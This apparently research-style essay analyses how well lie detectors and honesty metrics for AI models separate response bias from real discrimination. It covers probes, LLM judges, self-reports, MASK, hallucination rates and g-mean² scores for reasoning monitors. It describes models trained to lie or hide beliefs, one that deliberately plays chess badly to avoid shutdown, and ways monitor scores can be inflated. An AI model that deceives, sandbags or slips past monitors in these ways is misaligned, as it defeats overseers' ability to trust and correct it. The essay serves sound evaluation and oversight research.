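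The judge had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.85 on most models but only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which do not write out their reasoning separately. A judge that sees only a wrong answer can't easily tell a lie from a mistake, so it might rate many lies at 5 or 6. It could still rate honest answers lower than that, in which case it would rank the answers well and its low balanced accuracy would be due to the cutoff of 8.

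### Splitting the losses

Cooney and colleagues then tested the detectors on their 13 model organisms, whose hidden beliefs they had checked in the models' written reasoning. The judge remained fairly strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though that check favours a detector that reads the reasoning. The other three did much worse than on prompted lies. How much of each loss came from ranking can be estimated from AUROC. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow normal curves of equal width, the best threshold is midway between them, and

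$$\text{best balanced accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z(\text{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

An AUROC of 0.75 would therefore allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The difference between the prompted result and this best value is the loss from ranking, and any further shortfall comes from the threshold.

| | Apollo probe | Did-you-lie probe | Unrelated questions |
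|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, prompted lies | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| AUROC, trained lies | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Best possible on trained lies | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Actual result on trained lies | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| **Loss from ranking** | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| **Loss from threshold** | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The Apollo probe lost about as much accuracy from its threshold as from its ranking. On the trained lies, it ranked answers as well as the did-you-lie probe, so the gap between their balanced accuracies (0.52 against 0.65) is little evidence of which probe's scores are more informative. The unrelated-questions method failed mainly because it ranked answers poorly.

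These estimates are rough because the published figures are medians. The organism with the median AUROC may not be the one with the median balanced accuracy, and a median can hide large differences between organisms. The starting values are also uncertain. Cooney and colleagues describe them as results for the same models or the corresponding base models, but for the two base models their appendix reports 0.76 and 0.80 for unrelated questions, not 0.85, and 0.93 and 0.88 for the did-you-lie probe, not 0.81. This uncertainty affects the estimated losses from ranking but not those from the threshold, which depend only on the results for trained lies.

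The conclusion that the Apollo probe lost accuracy because of its threshold depends less on assuming normal curves. An AUROC of 0.75 guarantees that some threshold reaches a balanced accuracy of about 0.65, whatever the shape of the curves, because an ROC curve that stayed closer to the diagonal would enclose a smaller area. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 is well below this minimum. The did-you-lie probe's 0.65 is about equal to it, so that probe may have lost nothing from its threshold.

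A threshold can carry over as intended and still give low balanced accuracy. With an AUROC of 0.75 and normal curves, a detector that flagged 1% of honest answers would catch only 8.5% of lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The Apollo probe's 0.52 is close to that, so its threshold may have worked roughly as intended. Under the same assumptions, the did-you-lie probe could reach its 0.65 only by flagging at least 13% of honest answers. The detector with the better balanced accuracy may therefore be the one that missed its 1% target. But if some lies stand out much more than others, the did-you-lie probe could have caught about 31% of lies with 1% false alarms. Its hit rate would distinguish these cases, because the false-alarm rate equals the hit rate plus 1 minus twice the balanced accuracy. A strict threshold may still suit an overseer who screens millions of mostly honest answers, despite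 its poor balanced accuracy.

To find out whether training or the kind of lie caused the losses, Cooney and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen model the instructions behind one pair of organisms, which hide that they know the user's gender. On these prompted lies, the Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and the unrelated-questions detector had 0.51. They conclude that neither detector generalises to this style of lying, even without training. But the AUROCs were 0.68 for the Apollo probe and 0.65 to 0.70 for the unrelated-questions detector, so better thresholds could have raised balanced accuracy to roughly 0.61 to 0.64. The did-you-lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90, which suggests that its losses on the trained versions came from training.

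### How a calibration error raised a hit rate to 96%

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The method scores each response by averaging the scores of its words, so the threshold should be the value that only 1% of honest responses exceed. The code instead pooled the individual word scores from all the responses and used the value that 1% of the words exceeded. With the threshold set on whole responses, the hit rate on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

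The direction is a little surprising. Averages vary less than single words, so one might expect the threshold for words to be stricter. One possible explanation is that some short honest responses had high averages. These responses would contribute few words to the pool but count as much as any other response in the corrected calculation.

The correction changed neither the activations nor the ranking, so AUROC would have stayed the same. But a d′ calculated from the reported rates would fall from 4.1 to 2.9. If the corrected threshold really gives 1% false alarms and the curves are normal and equally wide, catching 96% of lies requires a false-alarm rate of about 12%. In 10,000 honest answers, that is about 1,200 false alarms instead of 100. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly change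 the hit rate.

A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate is unreliable because it depends on only the highest-scoring honest answers, about five out of 500 calibration responses. Calibrating on more responses helps, but they also need to come from conversations like those where the detector will be used. Answers to control questions, which Hollinsworth and colleagues used for their probe, are better for calibration than answers to everyday requests.

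### The same verdicts from very different rankings

*Liars' Bench*, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers both prompted and trained lies. Cooney and colleagues cite its finding that activation probes and the unrelated-questions detector had near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings. The detectors may have ranked answers at random, or they may have given nearly every answer the same label.

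A contest inspired by *Liars' Bench* shows how different these cases can be. In July 2026, 19 teams competed to detect lies by versions of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super on two sets of conversations, called Iris and Notus. A team from the research group EleutherAI published both AUROC and balanced accuracy for the organisers' standard detectors. The last column of the table below is the balanced accuracy that the best threshold would give, calculated from AUROC with the formula above.

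| Detector | Model and dataset | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up probe | Qwen, Iris | 0.989 | 0.818 | 0.95 |
| Mean probe | Qwen, Iris | 0.950 | 0.635 | 0.88 |
| Did-you-lie probe | Qwen, Iris | 0.854 | 0.500 | 0.77 |
| Unrelated questions | Gemma, Iris | 0.786 | 0.502 | 0.71 |
| Judge | Qwen, Notus | 0.526 | 0.512 | 0.52 |
| Did-you-lie probe | Gemma, Iris | 0.338 | 0.500 | – |

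Each row describes one detector on one set of answers, so the problem with medians does not arise. The did-you-lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.500 on both Qwen and Gemma. On Qwen it ranked answers well, but its threshold must have flagged almost everything or almost nothing. On Gemma it ranked lies below honest answers about two thirds of the time. An evaluator who saw only balanced accuracy could not tell the badly placed threshold on Qwen from the reversed ranking on Gemma. The judge on Notus ranked answers barely better than chance, so no threshold could have helped.

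The organisers ranked teams by balanced accuracy for three weeks and then switched to AUROC. EleutherAI's final entry with access to the models' internals averaged 0.945 on AUROC and 0.890 on balanced accuracy, so its thresholds were about as good as its AUROC allowed. During the main phase the team could submit every 30 minutes and see the results, an advantage that an auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not have.

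Reversed rankings were also common outside the contest data. After the contest, EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a wider collection of datasets. Every probe did very well on some datasets and significantly worse than chance on at least one. Flipping a probe's verdicts would help only if the evaluator knew in advance which datasets reverse its ranking.

EleutherAI also guarded against response bias in its judge, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The judge chose between "(A) honest" and "(B) deceptive", then again with the options in the opposite order, so a bias toward the letter A or the first option should largely cancel out. A general tendency to call answers deceptive would remain, but it would affect the threshold and not the ranking.

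A detector can achieve a good AUROC without finding signs of lying in the answer. EleutherAI paired 120 trivia questions with the same reply, that the model did not know the answer. In all five trials, Gemma 3 27B had answered half of the questions correctly and the other half incorrectly, so the reply counted as a lie only for the first half. Three judge models separated the two halves with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, although the replies were identical. Whether the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model could answer the question itself was an even better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges were apparently using their own knowledge to estimate what Gemma knew. This is real discrimination, but it might disappear for secrets the judge cannot know.

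### Reversing the question

The did-you-lie probe depends on a yes/no question, so a model's bias towards "yes" or "no" might affect it. Cooney and colleagues trained two more versions with questions to which a model that had lied would answer "no" if it were now being truthful. The median balanced accuracy across their models was 0.82 for "did you lie?" and 0.79 for both reversed questions, "were you being honest with that response?" and one asking whether the answer was truthful. The effect varied by model. Reversing the question lowered balanced accuracy for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.87 to 0.73 or 0.78, depending on the wording, but raised it for Qwen3.5 4B from 0.82 to 0.85 or 0.88.

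The small average difference suggests that the method does not depend much on the wording, but it does not show that the probe ignores the word the model is about to say. In the training data for "did you lie?", models that had lied sometimes confessed and sometimes denied it, but Cooney and colleagues removed cases where an honest model falsely confessed. A "yes" therefore always came from a liar, and a probe could learn to treat it as a sign of lying. When they reversed the question and trained a new probe, that probe could learn to treat "no" the same way.

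A stricter test would keep one probe fixed and ask both versions of the question about the same answers. If the probe mainly detected an upcoming "yes", its scores would move in the wrong direction when the question was reversed. Reporting AUROC would also help, because Cooney and colleagues set a new threshold for each wording, which could account for part of the 0.03 difference.

### Asking the model itself

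A simpler way to detect lies is to ask the model whether it lied. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), researchers working with Anthropic trained models to answer more accurately. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings where models tended to lie without being trained to. In one, a chess program would be shut down if it played too well. In another, a model picked an answer because it was marked with a star, then gave a different reason.

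Researchers trained versions of Gemma 3 on about 5,000 examples at a time, half of them lies, to answer A for "yes, I lied" or B for "no, I was truthful". They measured AUROC instead of accuracy so that a badly placed threshold would not count against a detector. On the kinds of lie used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Because AUROC measures how well a detector ranks lies above truthful answers, resetting the threshold for each new kind of lie would not have fixed this failure.

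Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and more varied training data did not help the detectors generalise. Training on claimed inability with pictures made of text characters generalised to deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not generalise to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the detectors learned the surface features of each setting. A model may also have no access to the cause of its own answer. If the part of the computation that produces the explanation has no information about the star, asking the model whether its explanation was a lie cannot retrieve that information.

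Without any training, the much larger Qwen3-235B identified lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. The models generally did better when asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when asked whether "you" had. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character. But the questions also differed in format. The "you" question asked for a single letter, while the "assistant" question let the model write a rationale and give a score from 1 to 100, which alone could improve the ranking. EleutherAI found that asking Qwen 3.5 27B to judge its own conversations as if another model had produced them worked very well, but the approach did not transfer to Gemma or Nemotron.

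The labels may partly explain Qwen3-235B's near-perfect result. GPT-5 reviewed the original labels and changed about a quarter of them. In a small check, a human annotator agreed with GPT-5 on 53 of 65 examples. If GPT-5 was wrong on the other 18%, and its errors were unrelated to a detector's scores, even a perfect detector could not have exceeded an AUROC of about 0.82. Qwen3-235B's result of 0.98 or more therefore suggests that the annotator was wrong in some cases, that this sample was unusually hard, or that Qwen and GPT-5 apply similar criteria for what counts as a lie.

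The self-classification AUROCs from Wang and colleagues' earlier study at Anthropic fall between these results. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a short summary of that study, concludes that models trained to lie can still detect their own lies when asked separately. The table shows what the AUROCs from both studies would mean in use, again assuming normal curves of equal width. The tests differed, so the table does not rank the methods.

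| Detector | AUROC | Best balanced accuracy | Lies caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma 3, new kinds of lie | 0.70–0.75 | 0.64–0.68 | 6–8.5% |
| Untrained self-classifier (Wang) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 15% |
| Honesty-trained self-classifier (Wang) | 0.88 | 0.80 | 25% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 3, familiar kinds of lie | 0.95 | 0.88 | 50% |
| Prompted Qwen3-235B | 0.98–0.99 | 0.93–0.95 | 72–83% |

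Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.88 would miss three quarters of lies if an overseer could tolerate only 1% false alarms. That miss rate assumes the evaluator has found, in advance, a threshold that gives exactly 1% false alarms in use.

### AI judges of human lies

Language models have also been used to judge whether people are lying. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) describes 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older and fairly small Google model, judged recordings of people. In one study, the results were close to pure response bias: the model was right about 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the truths, according to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025).

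With "lying" as the yes answer, the hit rate is 85.8% and the false-alarm rate is 80.5%, which gives a d′ of 0.21 and a c of −0.97. The model called about five in six speakers liars, almost regardless of whether they were lying. A judge that made the same number of accusations at random would have caught about 83% of the lies, so nearly all of the 85.8% hit rate comes from the model's bias toward answering "lying".

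The same model had the opposite bias when people talked about their feelings towards friends. It was right 57.7% of the time and judged 71.7% of the statements true. If half of the statements were lies, these figures correspond to a hit rate of 36% and a false-alarm rate of 21%, which give a d′ of 0.46 and a c of +0.59. The change of topic moved the criterion by about 1.6 standard deviations, far more than it changed discrimination, so a threshold chosen for one topic would be badly wrong for the other.

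A model that readily accuses people of lying is less accurate when most of them are honest. In the first experiment, the model correctly judged 85.8% of lies and 19.5% of truths. At those rates, its overall accuracy would be 53% if half of the speakers were lying and 26% if only a tenth were. Markowitz and Levine also tested it on a set of interviews with a realistic share of liars, and it got just 15.9% right, while people get more than 70% right. Because 15.9% is below both rates from the first experiment, the share of liars can't fully explain it, and the model must also have judged these interviews less accurately.

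Other language models tend to judge statements to be true. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that models with step-by-step reasoning judged statements true less often than models without it, but still more often than people do. Several advanced models, including o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1, were good at recognizing true statements but poor at detecting lies.

People also tend to judge statements as true. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies by Bond and DePaulo, in which people correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies. Those averages give a d′ of 0.20 and a c of +0.18. In the experiment with the 85.8% hit rate, Gemini therefore discriminated lies from truths about as well as the average person in the meta-analysis, though on different material. It caught far more lies because it judged far more people to be lying, including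 four out of five of those telling the truth.

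## Which published honesty metrics mix bias with discrimination

Gemini's 85.8% hit rate on liars looked impressive only without its false-alarm rate. Many published honesty metrics omit the false-alarm rate or combine it with other figures, but readers can still check them by calculating the scores of two imaginary models, one that always confesses and one that never does. Neither model's reports carry any information, so a metric that measures discrimination should score both at chance. If either scores higher, a real model could raise its score by confessing more often or less often, whatever it had done.

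The constant answer takes a different form in metrics that concern lies, guesses or monitors. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts models under pressure to state falsehoods and counts how often they do. Its constant responders are a model that always evades the question and one that always says what the prompt calls for. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines a "hallucination rate" for factual questions, where declining to answer takes the place of confessing. OpenAI's g-mean² measures how well a monitor can detect something, such as the influence of a hint, from a model's written reasoning, so a flag from the monitor takes the place of a confession. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses g-mean² to compare models before and after training that shortens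 their reasoning.

| Metric | Published use | Always confesses | Never confesses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfessed violations as a share of all cases | OpenAI's 4.4% | 0%, the best score | The share of cases with a violation | Mixes |
| Confession rate among guilty cases | *AuditBench* | 100%, the best score | 0% | Mixes |
| MASK honesty score | Ren and colleagues | 100% if it always evades | As low as 0% if it always lies | Mixes |
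| Hallucination rate | Jackson and colleagues | 0%, the best score, if it always declines | Up to 100% if it never declines | Mixes |
| Plain accuracy | Ren and colleagues, for self-reports | The share of guilty cases | The share of innocent cases | Mixes |
| Expected calibration error | Servajean and Servajean discuss calibration without this score | The share of innocent cases | The share of guilty cases | Mixes |
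| Balanced accuracy | Cooney and colleagues | 50% | 50% | Partly separates |
| g-mean² | Lewis-Lim and colleagues | 0 | 0 | Partly separates |
| AUROC | Hopkins and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 | Separates if the scores are finely graded |
| Hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate | Hollinsworth and colleagues | Exceeds the permitted false-alarm rate | 0% | Separates if the threshold meets the limit on the test itself |
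| M-ratio | Servajean and Servajean | Undefined | Undefined | Separates, roughly, for two-choice questions |

A metric that separates bias from discrimination must give the same score to a responder that always says yes and one that always says no, but this is not enough. Balanced accuracy gives both 50%, yet it still changes when the responder's threshold for saying yes shifts and its discrimination stays the same.

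### Honesty scores and evasive answers

Ren and colleagues built MASK to measure honesty separately from knowledge. A model that repeats a falsehood it believes is mistaken but not lying, so they first find out what the model believes. They ask about the relevant fact three times in neutral terms, with two more questions for yes-or-no facts. Then they give the model a task, such as writing a press statement or a grant proposal, in which the truth would be inconvenient. Another language model identifies what each answer asserts, and an assertion that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. The honesty score is one minus the share of all cases in which the model lies.

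An evasive answer or a refusal does not count as a lie, so it raises the score as much as an honest answer does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, lied in 26.6% of cases, which gives it a score of 73.4%. None of the models compared was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27 points of Claude's score came from cases where it evaded the question, refused or had no consistent belief. Ren and colleagues also chart the honest, evasive and lying shares separately, which is more informative than the score.

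Cases without a consistent belief also complicate comparisons between models of different ability. Under the benchmark's definition, a model cannot lie about something it has no settled belief about, and smaller models gave inconsistent answers more often. Models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores (a rank correlation of −0.60), but this may be partly because small models had fewer beliefs to contradict. Ren and colleagues remove this advantage in some of their analyses by excluding cases without a consistent belief.

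They also report a plain accuracy for self-reports. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they asked it a follow-up question to which "No" meant admitting a lie. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or clearly been honest. How good that is depends on the share of lies among those cases. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of all cases. If it was honest in, say, 20%, lies made up 69% of the cases compared, and a model that always answered "No" would have matched 69% of the labels. At that share, a model that admits 95% of its lies but also wrongly confesses to lying in 42% of its honest answers would score about 83.6%. So would a model that admits 78% of its lies and wrongly confesses in only 4% of its honest answers, although the two models' d′ values differ (1.85 and 2.52). The first case is a real concern because Braun found that GPT-4o tends to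 favour the word "no".

### Guessing and declining

Independent testers at Artificial Analysis publish the hallucination rate for new models as they come out. Jackson and colleagues, who work there, sort answers to factual questions into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and not attempted ($a$), and define

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

This metric is the fraction of a model's responses that were wrong, among the questions it did not answer correctly. If declining counts as the "confession", the metric is roughly a miss rate. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident, so the result also depends on how each model interprets that instruction.

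The latest scores are 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). These are much higher than the scores of Google's newest models in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The table below converts the October figures into outcomes per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy can be calculated from its hallucination rate and its overall score on the test, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

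| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Carbon gives about 10 more correct answers than Argon and 2.5 more incorrect ones, so four out of five of the extra answers are right. Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more correct answers than Carbon and 13 more incorrect ones, so only a little over a third of the extra answers are right. A single model would produce the same pattern if it answered more and more questions in order of decreasing confidence. The three models surely differ in knowledge too, but these figures do not show that Argon is better than Opus 5.5 at distinguishing the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

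The denominator adds a second distortion because it includes questions that the model could have answered correctly but declined. Suppose a model can answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 20 of the other 40, and declines the rest. Its hallucination rate is 50%. If it then also declines 20 of the questions it can answer, the rate falls to 20 out of 60, or 33%, although it guesses just as often on the questions it can't answer.

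A tester would also need the rate of wrongly declined questions, which is the share of the questions a model can answer that it declines when allowed to. Measuring this rate requires a second run in which the model must answer every question. Accuracy, which Artificial Analysis also publishes, is only a partial substitute because it falls both when a model doesn't know an answer and when it knows the answer but declines to give it.

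A model can have a lower hallucination rate than another and still be wrong in a larger share of its answers. In Jackson and colleagues' original results, the hallucination rate was 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 64% for Grok 4. But Haiku got 16% of all questions right and about 22% wrong, so more than half of its full answers were wrong. Grok 4 got about 39% right and 39% wrong, so about half of its full answers were wrong. Haiku guessed far less often, but its answers were less reliable, mainly because it had less factual knowledge.

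A score that combines the figures still depends on how willing a model is to answer. The test's overall score gives zero to a model that declines everything, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have placed it fourth out of 36 models at launch. Two models can also get nearly the same score with very different accuracy and hallucination rates. On an earlier version of the questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports 42 points for Argon, with 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate, and 43 points for GPT-6 Astra, with 63% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that in the organisation's broader Intelligence Index, accuracy on these questions counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. A model that declined everything would earn the full 5% for its hallucination rate, which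 is the same total a model would earn from both components by answering everything and getting half of it right.

### Calibration error

Expected calibration error applies to models that state a probability, for example that an answer is right or that a run contains a violation. The evaluator sorts the cases into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its cases in which the statement was true:

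$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\bigr|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of cases in group $k$, $N$ is the total number of cases, and zero is the best score. A model can get a perfect score by always stating the same intermediate confidence, if that confidence matches its accuracy. For example, if 80% of its answers are right and it always states 80% confidence, its calibration error is zero, even though its confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The table does not show this weakness, because a model that is always certain of its guilt has a calibration error equal to the share of innocent cases.

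Servajean and Servajean describe the reverse case, a responder that states 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. Its ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but if 80% of its answers are right, its calibration error is about 0.2, far worse than that of the model whose confidence never changes. Calibration error is worth reporting because it matters to users who read stated confidence as a probability, but it should be reported with AUROC.

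### g-mean² and monitors of written reasoning

In its simplest form, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses, g-mean² is the hit rate times the correct-rejection rate:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = H\,(1 - F)$$

A monitor that always flags has a correct-rejection rate of zero, and one that never flags has a hit rate of zero, so both score zero. Between those extremes, the criterion affects the score even more than it affects balanced accuracy. With a d′ of 2.12, the score is 0.72 at a false-alarm rate of 10% and 0.49 at a rate of 50%. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* treats monitorability as a property of the evaluated model, independent of the monitor's abilities, but rewording the monitor's instructions could lower the score from 0.72 to 0.49 for the same reasoning.

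A monitor that flags half of all cases at random has a g-mean² of 0.25. A monitor with a d′ of 2.12 has a g-mean² of only 0.17 if its criterion is so lenient that it flags 99.9% of guilty cases and 83% of innocent ones. A monitor can therefore discriminate well and still have a g-mean² below 0.25.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues use a more elaborate form, designed for tests in which the researcher plants a cue, such as a remark that most colleagues favour answer A. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and judges whether the cue influenced the answer. No one can label the individual cases, because a model that answers A might have done so anyway. The researchers therefore run each question many times with and without the cue and compare how often the model gives the cued answer. Suppose it does so in 60% of runs with the cue and 20% without. Then at least 40 of the 60 points, or two thirds of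 the cued answers, are due to the cue. The monitor gets full marks for hits if it flags at least that fraction:

$$\text{hit score} = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\text{share of cued answers flagged}}{2/3}\right)$$

The score multiplies this by the geometric mean of two correct-rejection rates, one for runs without the cue and one for runs with the cue where the model gave another answer.

A monitor can get full marks for hits without flagging the right answers. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that the flagged group includes both answers the cue caused and answers the model would have given without it. In the example, if the cue caused exactly 40 of the 60 cued answers, a monitor could flag only 20 of those 40, plus the other 20, and still get full marks, though its real hit rate would be 50%.

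A monitor that ignored the reasoning and flagged every cued answer would also score well. Its hit rate would be 100%, it would correctly reject every uncued answer, and its only errors would be on the 20% of runs without the cue that still end in the cued answer. Its score would be √0.8, or 0.89. Lewis-Lim and colleagues guard against this in their prompt for medical questions, which tells the monitor not to count a model that reaches the cued answer on clinical grounds. Their prompt for another set of tests tells the monitor to answer "not verbalized" whenever it is unsure, which makes its criterion stricter. Since the monitor and its prompt stay the same for every model, comparisons between models are fairer than the absolute scores.

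Some monitoring studies keep only the half of the metric that counts hits. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares the share of flags with the minimum share in the same way and caps the result at 1, but apparently has no term for false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would get the full score. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports balanced accuracy on one set of tasks but only recall (the hit rate) on a set of programming problems, where it rose from 1.4% to 37.4% after training. If a change of criterion alone produced that rise, it would also have raised a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to about 11%. Measuring the false-alarm rate on a few hundred innocent solutions would show whether this happened.

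Barak and colleagues applied g-mean² to confessions by giving a monitor the model's confession in addition to its reasoning, or instead of it. The monitor often did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, though confessions improved the score in some tests. They point out that many of these tests concern the influence of a hint, which is not wrongdoing and so not something a confession has to mention. A confession could also make the monitor more likely to flag any run, which would raise or lower g-mean² even if the confession added no information. Publishing the hit and false-alarm rates for each condition would show whether confessions changed the monitor's discrimination or only its tendency to flag runs.

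### Metrics that separate the two, and their conditions

AUROC separates the two only if the detector gives many distinct scores, since from plain yes/no answers it is just balanced accuracy.

The hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate compares detectors at the same strictness, so it is the most practical metric for an overseer who can investigate only a limited number of flags. It separates how well a detector ranks cases from where its threshold is set only if the evaluator sets that threshold using innocent cases from the test itself. A threshold set on other conversations can produce a different false-alarm rate on the test. The metric also describes only one point on the ROC curve, and another detector may be better at a different point.

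M-ratio has the narrowest use of the three metrics because it works only for two-choice questions. Even on those, skill and overall confidence affect it slightly.

None of the three helps if the guilty and innocent cases differ in topic or in some other way that a detector can recognise.

### When a simple rate is enough

An overseer deploys a model with one confession prompt, or a detector with one threshold, and will never use the rest of the ROC curve. For such a decision d′ is a detour. What matters is the expected cost,

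$$b\,(1-H)\,C_M + (1-b)\,F\,C_F$$

where $b$ is again the share of runs with a violation, $C_M$ is the cost of a missed violation and $C_F$ is the cost of investigating a false alarm. If misses are catastrophic and checks are cheap, a shift towards confessing is a real improvement, whether or not the model has become any better at telling guilty runs from innocent ones.

Suppose a new prompt raises the hit rate from 80% to 94.5% and the false-confession rate from 10% to 30%, with no change in d′, and 1% of runs contain a violation. In 10,000 runs, the overseer catches 14.5 more violations but has to investigate 1,980 more innocent runs, or about 137 for each extra violation caught. A laboratory looking for attempts to steal model weights would probably accept that trade-off, but a bank looking for fraud in a harmless test might not.

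This defence supports reporting both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate at the operating point, but rarely the hit rate alone. If false alarms had no downside, the overseer would do best to investigate every run and would not need to ask the model. Anyone who relies on a hit rate is assuming that the false-alarm rate stays within some limit, so they need to know that rate too.

The same argument justifies the less obvious metrics, within limits. If violations are as common in the test as in real use, the share of all cases that are unconfessed violations equals the overseer's risk. OpenAI deliberately induced misbehaviour in its tests, so its 4.4% is not an estimate of that risk. MASK's score suits someone who wants to avoid being told falsehoods but doesn't mind evasive answers. Ren and colleagues state that they set out to measure explicit falsehoods, not withheld information.

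A simple rate is enough when the test uses the same prompt, threshold and mix of cases as the deployment, and when false alarms are either counted or shown to be tolerable. On its own, it does not establish that one model is more honest than another, or that training taught a model to recognise its violations.

### A design that keeps them apart

For claims of that kind, an evaluation needs equal numbers of runs in which the model broke a rule and runs in which it did not. For each run with a violation, the evaluator finds or creates an innocent run of the same task, with the same tools and similar length. If innocent runs are scarce, closing the loophole that the model exploited may produce more.

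In both kinds of run, the evaluator asks about the real violation and asks several control questions about violations that did not happen. The control questions should be plausible enough that an innocent model occasionally answers yes.

Half of the questions should have the opposite wording, such as "Did you follow every instruction?", so that "yes" means innocent. The difference in confession rates between the halves measures any bias towards the word "yes". Artificial Analysis includes a related test, AA-Symmetry, in an index for models that make decisions. It says the test checks whether a decision stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded, or when the question is negated. A model may also tend to accuse itself whatever the wording. Reversing the questions cannot remove that tendency, and only the innocent runs reveal it.

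With six-point ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, the evaluator can check whether guilty cases vary more than innocent ones. A separate forced-choice session, using difficult pairs of matched transcripts, adds a score that a bias towards answering yes cannot raise. If training raises the confession rate but leaves the forced-choice score unchanged, better recognition of violations probably does not explain the increase.

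If a model is compared before and after training, both versions should report on the same runs. The published results should include the four counts for each version and wording, with an interval for every rate. If another model decides what counts as a confession, people should check a sample from each version.

### Testing what training changed

A probit regression can combine all of this into one analysis. It predicts the probability of a confession from whether the run was guilty, whether the report came from the trained version, and the interaction of the two:

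$$P(\text{confession}) = \Phi\bigl(\beta_0 + \beta_G G + \beta_T T + \beta_{GT}\,G\,T\bigr)$$

$G$ is +½ for a guilty run and −½ for an innocent one. $T$ is 0 before training and 1 after it. Applying $z$ to both sides gives the two rates before training:

$$z(H) = \beta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_G, \qquad z(F) = \beta_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_G$$

Before training, the difference between the z-transformed hit and false-alarm rates is $\beta_G$, which is therefore d′, and their average is $\beta_0$, which is −c. After training, the difference is $\beta_G + \beta_{GT}$ and the average is $\beta_0 + \beta_T$. So the interaction $\beta_{GT}$ is the change in d′, and $\beta_T$ is the change in c with its sign reversed. A positive $\beta_T$ means the model confesses more readily after training.

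The symmetrical coding matters because coding guilt as 0 and 1, as many analysts would, makes $\beta_T$ the change in $z(F)$ alone. That change can be zero even when the criterion moves, if discrimination improves at the same time.

Consider an invented evaluation with 200 guilty and 200 innocent runs for each version of a model. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| | Before training | After training |
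|---|---|---|
| Guilty runs with a confession | 120, or 60% (53–67%) | 180, or 90% (85–93%) |
| Innocent runs with a confession | 10, or 5% (3–9%) | 40, or 20% (15–26%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 77.5% | 85% |
| g-mean² | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| d′ | 1.90 | 2.12 |
| c | 0.70 | −0.22 |

A developer could report that confessions to real violations rose by 30 points, and both balanced accuracy and g-mean² would seem to confirm that the model had become better at reporting. The regression gives a more cautious answer:

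| Term | Estimate | 95% interval | Meaning |
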